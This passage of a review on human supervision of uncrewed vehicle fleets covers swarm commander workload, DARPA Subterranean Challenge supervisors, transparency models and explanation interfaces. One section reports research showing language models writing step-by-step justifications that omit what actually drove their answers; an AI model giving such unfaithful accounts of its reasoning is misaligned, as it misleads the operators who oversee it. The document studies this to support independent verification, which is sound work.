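The team did not measure visual workload, although the commander's job was mainly visual. Nobody could wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the team used a constant value from a model of a different task, supervising a single simulated aircraft. The neural networks were also trained on that task. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the team filled the gaps with random values based on the meter's good readings. Several shifts had little or no speech data.

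Because of these problems, the true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3 per cent. The method may have missed overload when the commander had too much to look at, because a constant could not rise at those moments. Stress also raises the heart rate, and the networks apparently misclassified some of it as physical effort, which could have inflated the estimate.

During the first 35 minutes of the shift on the 16th, distinguished visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles in the air as possible. In that period, 16 per cent of the estimates showed overload, compared with 5 per cent in the rest of the shift. The longest episode of overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while B was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many the game had disabled and how many drones needed new batteries.

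The longest episode of the exercise lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds and came the next day, while the team was restarting the system after network failures. B had only 30 vehicles then, all simulated. Faults as well as vehicle numbers can evidently overload a commander. The table cannot separate the effect of swarm size from the effect of the individual commander, because B had a higher average workload than A and commanded both of the worst shifts.

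### Who looked after the individual robots

Commander A described feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose vehicles. In one shift with real and simulated drones, the software could assign either kind to a task. A had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, because launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew. One of the commanders said that selecting vehicles individually kept them from attending to anything at a higher level. Giving orders to groups had kept the workload manageable, but in this shift safety depended on which drones took off.

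The interface also needed a fast, reliable link, which the team did not always have. At one point the vehicle data arrived at least half a minute late, and the commanders kept assigning tasks even though they knew the displayed positions were wrong.

On the 17th, B launched a mission at 13:31 in winds that gusted to 45 kilometres an hour. Drones of an older model began falling almost immediately, but the headset was not receiving any vehicle data. Colleagues asked B to recall the drones, but B could not issue the order until the data returned, and the recall began at 13:37. For several minutes, the commander had no oversight of the drones, although other people could monitor them.

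Many people supported the commander. Safety spotters stood in the field, and others changed drone batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Someone set up the software that passed orders to the vehicles. When the game had disabled many drones, a person walked through the launch area with a device that revived them. A team member also told the commander which plans and tactics to start, so the commander did not make all the tactical decisions. Adams and colleagues list these roles but do not say how many people filled them.

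Another team in the programme divided the work differently. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander set objectives and adapted the plan but did not command the swarm directly. The number of vehicles per commander would be a poor guide to how many people that swarm needed.

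Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload during missions. They did not test how many failing vehicles a commander would notice without the spotters, so their conclusion that one person can supervise a swarm applies to directing it, not to overseeing each robot in it.

### One supervisor underground

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, only one person could communicate with a team's robots once they had entered the course, according to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022). DARPA wanted to limit human intervention and push teams towards greater autonomy. In the final, held in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, the robots had an hour to find 40 objects such as backpacks, phones and dummies representing survivors. A team scored a point for identifying an object and reporting its location to within 5 metres. Each team could submit only 45 reports, so the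 supervisor had to check the robots' findings carefully as well as manage the robots.

In AFCEA's *Robots Confront Challenges Underground*, Sean Humbert of the University of Colorado Boulder says that in the mine tunnels of the 2019 round, a robot was effectively off the network after the first bend, and its team no longer knew where it was or what it had found. Luca Carlone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose team had used five robots, told AFCEA that following the status and health of five at a time "already goes beyond the cognitive load of a human supervisor". He was arguing for full autonomy and did not cite a measurement.

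The team led by the Australian research agency CSIRO, which came second in the final, designed its display for periods when robots were out of contact. Chen, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Multi-modal User Interface for Multi-robot Control in Underground Environments*, describe a table that shows how long ago each robot last sent a message. The supervisor could set how long a robot might stay out of contact before it had to return within range and upload its data. A longer limit let the robot explore deeper but left the supervisor without news for longer.

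The supervisor could also mark a region as important or dangerous, and the robots would then favour or avoid tasks there. Robots that could still communicate with one another divided the tasks among themselves, so a group could keep working after losing contact with the base. When a robot reported a problem, the system announced the problem aloud, because the supervisor was often busy checking pictures of possible objects.

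Some teams gave their one supervisor human help. Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues (2024) report in *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* that Carnegie Mellon University's team used aides who reminded the supervisor of tasks. The aides did not operate the robots, but they did some of the remembering that supervision requires.

### Copilot, a checklist that runs itself

In the 2020 round, a crew member on Carlone's team, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) led, used a paper checklist to tell the supervisor what to do next. DARPA then cut the number of people in the staging area from ten to five, including the supervisor. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022) describes Copilot, the software assistant that took over the crew member's job.

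The first version of Copilot mostly reminded the supervisor of tasks. The supervisor no longer had to remember them, but still had to start, partly carry out and confirm many of them, and also had a new system to attend to. The second version generated a list of tasks for each robot, with their durations, deadlines and dependencies. Four robots had about 60 such tasks during setup and launch. Copilot recalculated the schedule about every 1.5 seconds, ran each task once its conditions were met and checked the result. It retried failed tasks and alerted the supervisor if they still failed. The supervisor still made certain decisions, including whether to send a robot into the cave.

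On one run in the final event, the team sent six robots into the course in 5 minutes 31 seconds. In 2020, each robot had taken more than five and a half minutes. At that rate, launching six would have taken over half of an hour-long run. The improvement was not due to Copilot alone, because the team had also redesigned the interface and gained another year and a half of experience.

The new interface also made object reports faster to check. Checking one had taken about 90 seconds, so someone doing nothing else could have checked 40 in an hour. Kaufmann and colleagues say the team met its new target of 15 seconds. This allowed the robots to send nearly six times as many uncertain findings without taking up more of the supervisor's time.

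In tests, the team ran up to 11 robots at once, but it preferred no more than six in the competition. Kaufmann and colleagues say this was mainly because the radio network had limited capacity. They say that using fewer robots also reduced the supervisor's workload, though they did not measure it. Their clearest result concerns preparation and launch, when the robots were still within reach, so it does not show whether Copilot helped the supervisor notice a robot failing deep in the cave.

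### Fourteen minutes in the Colorado team's final run

The University of Colorado's team finished third with four robots. In *Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, Biggie and Heckman identify two critical interventions by the team's supervisor. These began 3 and 22 minutes into the final run and lasted 14 minutes in total. The robots' mission software made the decisions the rest of the time.

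In the first intervention, the supervisor steered a robot through a narrow cave that its software had avoided because a robot was more likely to get stuck or fall there. The supervisor judged the ground beyond to be worth the risk. In the second, a robot could not plan a path through thick fog, so the supervisor drove it through using the robot's camera and then handed control back. According to *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023), the robot went on to explore several new areas and report six new objects. The team had not planned to send live camera pictures to the supervisor, but its flexible network let it add them with a simple change of settings.

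Both interventions depended on the supervisor knowing what an obstacle was and what might lie behind it. Together they took up nearly a quarter of the hour. The team says the supervisor could intervene like this only because the other three robots managed by themselves during that time.

Fourteen minutes across four robots is 3.5 minutes per robot. If the robots needed no other attention, one supervisor could handle about 17 of them, according to a fan-out calculation. But counting only interventions leaves out the time spent watching robots and checking their findings. The team had deliberately stopped at four so that the supervisor could keep track of each robot's data and deal properly with problems.

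Two of the four robots failed before the run ended. One fell on steep, rough ground, and the other had a hardware fault. The team considered such failures almost impossible to predict, and a single run is not enough to tell whether closer supervision would have saved either robot.

### The same robots with and without an operator

In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) ran the CSIRO team's robots with and without an operator to find out what the operator contributes. Their paper covers 16 missions, but the comparison uses only 12 of them.

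The other four were hour-long runs in Australian caves, and the researchers analysed them afterwards. The teams scored 4 points in every run, for a total of 16 out of a possible 44. Operators drove robots by hand for less than 9 minutes of the four hours, mostly to send them to new areas. Because the operators had intervened so little, Robinson and colleagues wondered how well the robots would do alone.

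The 12 comparison missions each lasted half an hour and took place at a test site in Brisbane. Each of the three courses had 16 hidden objects. Ten missions used three robots, and two used four. Two operators, who had each done about 100 earlier runs, completed a pair of missions on every course. In the first mission of each pair, they could intervene as they liked. In the second, they started the robots and then only checked the objects the robots reported.

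| | Operator could intervene | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scored, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| From detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| From review to submission | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

Robinson and colleagues calculated a 10.52 per cent gain in objects for teams with an operator by dividing the difference between the two scores by their average. Measured against the score of the robots alone, the gain was 11.1 per cent. Much of the operator's value came from getting robots past particular obstacles. In one pair of missions, a new barrier left a narrow gap, and the robots working alone failed to explore the area beyond it, while the operator got the robots through.

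The operator made little difference on easier ground. In the last four missions, teams with and without an operator covered about the same area. In the final pair of missions, the robots working alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the team with an operator. In the first pair, the team with an operator had reached 15 objects more than 11 minutes sooner than the robots working alone.

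The experiment gives no real evidence that operators made the robots safer. Safety events occurred once every 563 minutes of robot time with an operator and once every 371 minutes without, which the paper reports as a 34 per cent reduction. But there were only five events, and both conditions had almost the same total running time. Two events occurred with an operator and three without, which is the most even split possible.

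Operators who could intervene took longer to handle the robots' reports. They had more to do and reported significantly greater mental demand, but the comparison exaggerates the delay. When the robots worked alone, the operator could not correct a wrong position or label, which probably made each report quicker to handle. The operators also had no instruction to respond as fast as possible. Still, such a delay would matter if the report were about an injured person.

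The order of the missions may have favoured the robots working alone, because the operator had just seen the same course and could recognise genuine finds more easily. With only two operators, both experts, the results may also depend on their personal habits. One of them said a bad mood had made him want to intervene more.

Watching the robots work alone made both operators trust them more and expect to intervene less in future, although they often could not tell why a robot had chosen its route. One recalled a cave run in which operators had taken control because they did not trust the automation, then rolled the robots over and damaged them.

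As in the OFFSET trial, other people looked after the individual robots. A safety observer with an emergency stop followed each one. One operator said he did not concentrate much on safety "because I know there's people watching them". The other said he had no real way of knowing that a robot had a motor fault until he got round to checking it and saw it had not moved. In a collapsed tunnel there would be no observers, and the operator would have to find such faults alone.

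### Mine trucks and ocean gliders

Mining companies and oceanographers operate uncrewed fleets every day, but their staffing is a useful guide only for similar tasks. An autonomous haul truck follows mapped routes on private roads. If something blocks its way, it can stop, and staff at the mine can drive out to it. Supervising one is more like supervising a survey robot on firm, familiar ground than a robot in a collapsed tunnel. An ocean glider moves slowly up and down through the water and surfaces every few hours to report by satellite, so its pilot knows roughly when it will next need attention. The same would be true of any underwater vehicle that surfaces on a schedule, but vehicles under ice can't do that, so a glider pilot's workload is no guide to supervising them.

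A fair comparison would count the maintenance and recovery crews as well as the people at the screens, and set that total against the hours worked and the vehicles damaged or lost. On that basis, the OFFSET commander's ratio of vehicles to people would look far less impressive.

### Why 100 can be manageable and five too many

Carlone was talking about following the status and health of each robot. JPL's interface had to cover more than 30 sensors and status indicators per robot, or over 150 for a team of five. The supervisor also had to check reported objects. The OFFSET commander could ignore most of these details as long as enough vehicles carried out each tactic.

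Suppose a person needs 10 seconds to check a vehicle. Checking five takes 50 seconds, which leaves little time for anything else if each needs a check every minute. Checking 100 takes almost 17 minutes. Many of the OFFSET drones could not stay in the air that long, so one could take off and crash between two checks. The same person could still send out all 100 with a few orders. The pilots in the FleetScape simulation, who had to follow individual drones, began to lose track of them with far fewer than 100.

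Losing a vehicle also matters less to a large team than to a small one. The OFFSET vehicles cost about $750 to $3,900 each, and others could often take over a lost vehicle's task. A commander who sends ten drones to survey a building may lose two and still get the survey. The Colorado team lost two of its four robots in its final run.

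## What should a vehicle show and explain to its operator?

The displays for JPL's cave robots and the OFFSET swarm mostly showed what the vehicles were doing. When a vehicle does something unexpected, its operator also needs to know why and what will happen if nobody intervenes.

Suppose an underwater vehicle is surveying the seabed in long parallel lines. It abandons one line 600 metres before the end and turns towards the recovery point. The crew sees only a change of course on the ship's chart. The vehicle could be short of power, avoiding an obstacle or responding to a faulty sensor, and the crew should act differently in each case.

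### The three levels of the SAT model

In 2014 Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and colleagues published the *Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency* (SAT) model. It sorts what a robot or program should convey to the person working with it into three levels, which support Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) describes Level 1 as the machine's current state, goals and plan. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the limits it took into account. Level 3 is the outcome it predicts, with the chance of success and the uncertainty.

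To apply this to the abandoned survey line, suppose the vehicle uses one percentage point of battery every three minutes and must reach the recovery point with at least 20 per cent left.

| SAT level | Report to the crew | What the crew can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left the line at 14:32. Heading for the recovery point, 3,600 m away. Battery 41%. | The plan has changed |
| 2 | A current has cut speed towards the recovery point from 1.3 to 1.0 m/s. Finishing the line first would leave 16% on arrival, below the 20% limit. | The vehicle is saving power, not avoiding an obstacle |
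| 3 | Arrival at 15:32, give or take 6 minutes, with 19 to 23% battery. | When to expect the vehicle, and that it may still arrive just below the limit |

With level 1 alone, the crew would have to guess the reason. Level 2 gives them a reason they can check against the ship's own instruments. If those show no current, the vehicle may have measured it wrongly and abandoned the line unnecessarily. Level 3 adds a forecast that the vehicle should be 1,200 metres closer by 14:52, which the crew can compare with later reports. If they lose contact, they can also use the forecast to work out when the vehicle is overdue.

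In Endsley's account, understanding builds on perception and anticipation builds on both, but the SAT levels are independent, so a designer can provide any combination. A crew shown only levels 1 and 3 would know when to expect the vehicle but could not judge whether it had turned back for a good reason. Experiments have mostly favoured showing all three levels, though not in every task.

The information need not take up much space. Jessie Chen and colleagues describe a display for soldiers accompanying a simulated robotic mule. Icons show the mule's plan, the main reason for it (such as saving time) and the resources it is likely to use, and halos around some symbols mark uncertainty. The underwater vehicle could send its reason as a code and a few numbers, and software on the ship could turn them into words. This would add only a few bytes to a status message, and even a slow acoustic link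 could carry them.

### Two-way transparency

The original model covered only information passing from the machine to the person. In 2018 Jessie Chen and colleagues added the opposite direction, arguing that a machine cannot plan well without the person's aims and constraints. The person and the machine also each need information about which parts of a shared task belong to the other.

In the example, the crew may know that the ship is free to move 1,200 metres towards the vehicle. Moving it would shorten the trip back by 20 minutes and save almost 7 percentage points of battery, so the vehicle could finish the line and still arrive with about 23 per cent. The vehicle's software could not account for the move until somebody sent it the new recovery point. The crew would probably not have thought of moving the ship without the level 2 report, which showed that distance and battery were the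 problem.

Jessie Chen and colleagues want people to be able to correct the machine at every level, by changing its plan, an assumption in its reasoning or its prediction. The machine should also show how it interprets the person's actions. The mule's display shows how it interprets the soldiers' movements, so they can see when the interpretation is wrong. When the paper was written, the soldiers could not yet correct it through the display, and the team still had to add and test the controls.

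A change at one level usually affects the others. If the crew moves the recovery point, the old arrival time and battery forecast are no longer valid. The display has to replace all three together, or mark the old forecast as outdated until a new one arrives, which could take some time over a slow link. For a vehicle under ice, the crew has to give its input before the dive, such as how much of the reserve the vehicle may use to finish a line.

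### Turning the levels into a ship's display

The SAT model does not specify what a screen should show. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) works this out for a system that steers a ship clear of other vessels under human supervision. The researchers had observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information the task requires, according to the dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. Showing all of it at once would probably overload a supervisor, so the team divided it into layers.

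The layers follow a simple model of information processing, in which a system takes in data, analyses them, makes a decision and carries it out. The display starts with the decision and works backwards, because a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid a collision. The table shows what appears on the radar screen when another ship approaches head-on. The comparison with SAT is approximate.

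| Layer | What the supervisor sees | Closest SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for the next 18 minutes, a 12-degree turn to starboard, and "GW" for "give way" | 1 and part of 3 |
| Analysis | The ship on a collision course in red, another relevant ship in orange, the type of encounter, and where the supervised ship has room to manoeuvre | 2 |
| Input data | Every detected ship with its classification, and the condition of the sensors | The data behind level 2 |

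The team reviewed the design with two navigators, who described how they thought the system would resolve five traffic situations, not how they would resolve them themselves. This is a good way to test transparency, because an experienced navigator can find a safe manoeuvre without understanding the system. But two people can reveal only the more obvious faults in a design. In later simulator tests, reported in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred layers that helped them anticipate what would happen next.

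The traffic situations that van de Merwe and colleagues developed did not include bad weather or technical failures, where putting the input data last could be a disadvantage. If the radar misses a piece of ice, the planned track and the analysis will both look sound, and the only clue may be in the input data, which the supervisor opens last. In harsh environments, a display should therefore show a failing sensor, or conflicting readings from two sensors, next to the decision that depends on them.

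### Always shown, shown on request or pushed

A display can show information all the time, supply it when the operator asks, or send it as an alert. Permanent information takes up space and attention, and an alert interrupts other work. Information on request does neither, but operators don't ask about problems they haven't noticed. In the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, unnoticed problems caused far longer delays than queues did.

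The crew should always be able to see the underwater vehicle's position, its current task, the age of its last report and its predicted battery level on arrival. Abandoning the line should trigger an alert, because the crew may not be looking at the chart. The alert should give the main reason in a few words, and the measured current, the rejected alternative and the sensor readings can be available on request.

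MIRIAM, the chat interface from the trials in the Scottish sea loch, combines all three methods. A chart and a status table are always visible, and the operator can type questions. The software also announces events such as a fault or a low battery, and it pins critical alerts in view. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) asked 16 people to try it. Several liked the alerts, but two thought there was sometimes too much information. One of them suspected that this was because the simulation ran at eight times normal speed, at which updates four minutes apart would have appeared every 30 seconds.

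Zhang and colleagues propose that software should estimate the operator's condition and adjust what it explains and when. An overloaded operator would get only the most urgent information. This approach depends on a good estimate of workload, which was hard to obtain in the OFFSET trial. If the estimate were wrong, the software could add detail when the operator was already overloaded, or hide a reason the operator needed.

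### How MIRIAM finds a reason

Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh developed MIRIAM with SeeByte, a company that makes software for underwater vehicles. Normal behaviour can easily look like a fault to the operators of such vehicles. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle that surfaces mid-journey for a satellite position fix, then continues. The paper warns that operators who trust a vehicle less because they do not understand its behaviour may interrupt missions unnecessarily.

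*Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes how the team developed the reasons MIRIAM gives for a vehicle's behaviour. An expert watched recordings of missions and said aloud why the vehicle was behaving as it did. The team turned this commentary into a decision tree, a branching set of conditions that leads from a behaviour to its possible reasons.

If an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, the software first identifies the vehicle and the behaviour in the question. It then compares the tree with the mission's status and history and gives each possible reason a confidence level: high (above 80 per cent), medium (40 to 80) or low (below 40). Finally, it inserts the reasons into ready-made sentences. The team chose fixed wording because its customers, such as the military, prefer to avoid variation.

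In the team's example, the first answer gives two possible reasons, with medium confidence: the vehicle is going up for a position fix, or it is moving to its safe transit depth of 5 metres. When the operator asks again later, more data have arrived, and the answer gives the position fix as the reason, with high confidence. Operators can also ask why something is not happening, such as why a vehicle has gone a long time without a position fix. The answer may be that its rules forbid one during this part of the journey.

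### What the MIRIAM studies measured

The 16 people in the study by Robb and colleagues all worked for the company that made the chart display. They followed a simulated mission with both the chart and the chat. The experimenter paused the mission at set points to ask a total of eight questions, such as whether the battery would last to the recovery point. On average, participants answered 85 per cent correctly and used the chat for 6.3 answers and the chart for 3.9, sometimes combining the two.

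People who used the chat more also gave more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for how strongly each person preferred to think in spatial images. Robb and colleagues take this as evidence that adding chat supports situation awareness. But everyone had the chat, so the study could not show how well the same people would have done without it. Participants also seem to have been free to look up answers during the pauses, so the test may have measured how easily they could find a fact as much as whether they were already aware of it.

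The chat responded appropriately to 79 per cent of what people typed, or 86 per cent excluding misspellings and questions outside its scope. One participant asked what a "general electric fault" was and got no explanation. The team later added definitions.

A second study, *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), compared styles of explanation. Twenty-one specialists in underwater vehicles, seven for each style, watched three videos of missions in which an operator asked questions and MIRIAM answered. A terse reason might be that the vehicle was getting a position fix. The detailed version added that it was doing so at the start of a survey to improve the data. After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had increased their understanding.

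| Style of explanation | Understanding of what the vehicle was doing | Understanding of how such vehicles work | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several detailed reasons | 5.57 | 5.05 | 77% |
| One detailed reason | 5.19 | 4.81 | 68% |
| Several terse reasons | 6.14 | 5.57 | 72% |

Explanations that gave several terse reasons scored significantly higher than the other styles on both measures of understanding. The differences in trust were not significant, but participants trusted single-reason explanations least. This may be because the most likely reason changed in one video as more data arrived. Participants shown only one reason saw it replaced by another, while the others had seen both from the start.

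The study supports briefly listing the main possibilities while the cause is uncertain, but the evidence is limited. Participants rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the vehicle would do next. The analysis also appears to count each person's ratings of the three videos as separate observations, which would overstate the evidence from only seven people per group. By the third video, the single detailed reason scored highest for understanding how the vehicles work, so the ranking might change over a longer mission.

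The participants were also experts, who could fill in the details themselves. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues cite an earlier study of song recommendations, which found that ordinary users did best with several detailed reasons. A firefighter who has just received a search robot may need more explanation than its engineers do. The transparency standard IEEE 7001 also distinguishes between expert operators and other audiences, as Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023) note in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*.

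### Plausible reasons and actual causes

None of these studies tested whether MIRIAM's reasons were true. The decision tree records how an expert explains the vehicle's behaviour from the outside, so the same method can work with almost any vehicle, but an answer can be plausible and wrong. If a faulty depth sensor made the vehicle spiral up and the expert had never mentioned that possibility, MIRIAM could give a position fix as the reason. A high confidence level would only mean that the data fitted that branch of the tree better than the others.

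Gavriilidis and colleagues, also at Heriot-Watt and SeeByte, recorded five internal variables from the vehicle's software, including the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle, during ten simulated missions. They used the 5,056 resulting records to train a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the software. The surrogate, a small decision tree, predicted which of six behaviours the vehicle would show. Its predictions were right about 90 per cent of the time in simulation, and 99 per cent of the time in a trial with two uncrewed boats on the Charles River in Boston.

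The trial was easier than the simulation in one respect, because the boats never had to hold their position, a behaviour the surrogate had sometimes confused with others in simulation. More importantly, these figures measure how often the surrogate predicted the right behaviour, not how often it gave the right reason. Battery level and distance travelled usually change together, so two models can both predict that a vehicle will turn back even if one relies on battery level and the other on distance.

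In one simulated mission, the explanation was false because a vehicle had begun its survey before the variable for its progress was updated. The team suspects the surrogate lacked an internal variable it needed. The remaining errors in the Boston trial also involved confusing surveys with the journeys between them. Operators are especially likely to want an explanation when a vehicle changes what it is doing, so errors at these moments matter more than the overall accuracy suggests.

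Two methods gave different reasons for the same prediction. In the case with the false explanation, the surrogate's tree used three variables. The team also calculated *Shapley values*, which estimate how much each variable contributed to a prediction, and found a contribution from only one of the three.

The most direct remedy is to have the vehicle record the cause when it acts. If a rule made the underwater vehicle turn back, its software can store the rule, the forecast of 16 per cent and the limit of 20 per cent, and send them with the alert. Engineers can check a suspected cause by rerunning the vehicle's own software with the same data but a fuller battery. If the simulated vehicle still abandons the line, the decision did not depend on the low battery. Running the same test on the surrogate would only show how the surrogate responds.

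A neural network may have no single rule to record, but engineers can change its inputs and see whether its decision changes. They can also use an inferred reason as a hypothesis, especially when the communications link is too poor to send anything better. The display should mark that reason as inferred so that the operator doesn't mistake it for the vehicle's own record.

### Explanations written by language models

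A language model could replace MIRIAM's fixed sentences and answer questions that MIRIAM's rules do not cover. Operators can rely more on its answers when it only puts a recorded cause into words, because software or a person can check them against the record. If the model infers a cause from the mission data, its answer is a hypothesis, as MIRIAM's are, though usually more persuasively worded.

The hardest case is a language model that both plans the vehicle's actions and explains them. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. These were early models, but the result shows that a model can write a coherent explanation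 that leaves out what influenced its answer.

An operator should therefore not approve a plan merely because the explanation is convincing. When Claude chose waypoints for Perseverance, JPL engineers tested the drive commands in a simulation, so they did not have to rely on the model's account of its choices. For the underwater vehicle, a separate program could recalculate the battery forecast from the recorded speed and distance. If the result differed from the figures in the explanation, the crew would know that at least one was wrong.

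### Displays for groups of vehicles

An operator who supervises 20 vehicles through single-vehicle displays has 20 displays to check, even if each one is well designed. A group display has to summarise the team's state, highlight the vehicles that need attention, and let the operator look closely at one without losing sight of the others.

An average can hide the vehicles that most need attention. If 14 drones each have 64 per cent of their battery left and another has 4 per cent, the average is 60 per cent, which looks safe. A display is more useful if it shows the lowest value and the number of drones in each state, such as 11 surveying, three charging and one out of contact.

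Software can flag a vehicle when it crosses a fixed limit or when it differs from the rest. If nine underwater vehicles in the same area measure a current from the north and a tenth measures one from the south, the tenth probably has a faulty instrument, even though its reading is within the normal range. Comparing vehicles fails if all ten have the same fault. The software should also show a vehicle that is out of contact as planned differently from one that is overdue.

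### FleetScape

FleetScape, the drone display that Xu and colleagues tested in 2026, combines these functions in a mixed-reality headset. A "sandtable" in the middle shows the buildings, planned routes and drones in three-dimensional miniature. A flat map gives a stable overview, and a status board lists each drone's condition and any alerts. Sounds signal warnings and completed work. The display shows only the selected drone in full detail, with its heading and camera view, and reduces the others to simple markers.

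In early versions, selecting a drone made the sandtable rotate, zoom in and follow that drone. Pilots could take control faster, but they lost track of the wider mission, so the team replaced this with a gentler zoom. A pilot can fly only one drone by hand at a time. The others continue by themselves, or hold position if they have a serious problem.

The display also has a mark around each miniature to show how far the drone's true position may be from the one shown, up to 3 metres. When this uncertainty exceeds 1 metre, the system reports a lost signal, and a drone flying automatically normally stops and waits for help. The pilots then used the miniature for a rough position and the camera for precise flying. They could not have relied on the camera in dark water or thick smoke.

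Six pilots, five of them licensed, each used FleetScape with fleets of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. They had seven minutes per fleet to inspect five buildings with 532 waypoints. Three times in each session, the simulation paused and the display was hidden while the pilots answered questions about the mission and the drones. Awareness scores range from 0 to 1 and workload scores from 1 to 10.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
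|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Waypoints covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

These scores support the lower end of Xu and colleagues' range of five to ten drones more clearly than the upper end. Awareness of drone status, which includes lost signals and near collisions, fell sharply between five and ten drones and hardly changed after that. Awareness of the mission held up much better. So a pilot with ten drones could have a good idea of how the inspection was going but miss that a drone had stopped. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only six pilots and scores varied widely.

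The lower output per drone in the largest fleet is weaker evidence of overload, because there were too few waypoints for its drones to match the rate of the ten-drone fleet. The fifteen drones covered about 482 of the 532 waypoints, and matching that rate would have required 573.

The team had also calculated a fan-out of 10.6 from earlier trials. A drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for 25 seconds on average, so each took up 9.4 per cent of a pilot's time. Ten drones would take up 94 per cent. Cummings and Mitchell cite a limit of about 70 per cent, which would mean seven drones. Most of the professional pilots thought five was realistic for actual flights. One said that "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it", and that he would fly 15 only in a simulator.

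The pilots relied most on the three-dimensional view and said it made distances and heights easier to judge. But the study did not compare FleetScape with an ordinary screen, so it cannot show how much the view helped. FleetScape also had an accurate model of the buildings from the start. In a collapsed tunnel, the robots would have to build the map as they went, and a detailed miniature could make a guess about the terrain look like a measurement.

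Several pilots wanted to plan routes before take-off, and two suggested grouping drones by building so that they could monitor and command each group together. Such grouping would bring FleetScape closer to the OFFSET system's group orders. Xu and colleagues caution that the state of each drone still matters. If one drone in a group has a low battery and has also lost its position, they want the display to show that combination ahead of less urgent alerts.

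## Does more transparency make operators better at oversight?

The MIRIAM studies measured whether people could find facts about a vehicle or felt they understood it. Operators overseeing a vehicle also have to let it continue when its plan is sound and stop it when the plan is wrong. Researchers, mainly in the United States and Australia, have tested whether people can do this by giving them recommendations from planning software for uncrewed vehicles. Some of the recommendations are wrong, and the researchers vary how much detail the display gives to explain them.

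People usually make better decisions when they can see the software's reasons. But in some of the largest experiments, they improved only by accepting more correct advice, and they accepted wrong advice about as often as before.

### Why higher trust is not enough

Operators can err by accepting a wrong recommendation, which researchers call *misuse*, or by rejecting a right one, which they call *disuse*.

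| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

Trust helps only if it is *calibrated*, so that operators rely on the software when it is likely to be right and doubt it when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the software recommends 20 plans, of which 15 are right. One operator trusts it completely, accepts all 20 and is right 75 per cent of the time. Another accepts 12 of the right ones, rejects four of the five wrong ones and is right 80 per cent of the time. If a new display made the second operator as trusting as the first, a questionnaire would show higher trust, but the number of wrong plans carried out would rise from one to five.

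Other measures can mislead too. An operator may decide faster because the advice is clearer or because they have stopped checking it. Some researchers test situation awareness by pausing the simulation and asking operators questions. Others ask operators to rate their own awareness, but someone who has missed a fault may still rate it highly. Most researchers measure workload with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about six aspects of a task, such as mental demand and frustration.

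When operators supervise by exception, they can fail to intervene or intervene needlessly. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an experiment in which remote operators of an automated road vehicle saw a visual alert 10 seconds after the vehicle stopped. The researchers sometimes removed the alert, expecting operators to miss necessary interventions, but operators intervened more often without it. The researchers concluded that the alert had reassured operators that doing nothing could be the right response. Counting only missed interventions would not have revealed this benefit.

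### Adding reasons and uncertainty

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) ran one of the first experiments based on the SAT model, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles, and software offered two plans for each mission and recommended one. Every participant completed eight missions with each of three versions of the display. The first version showed only the plans. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and sensor coverage. The third also added uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed.

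In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as new intelligence or what the commander wanted. The rates below come from Bhaskara's (2017) review of the early experiments, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, written for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The last column combines the rates, weighted five to three for good and wrong recommendations.

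| Display | Good advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
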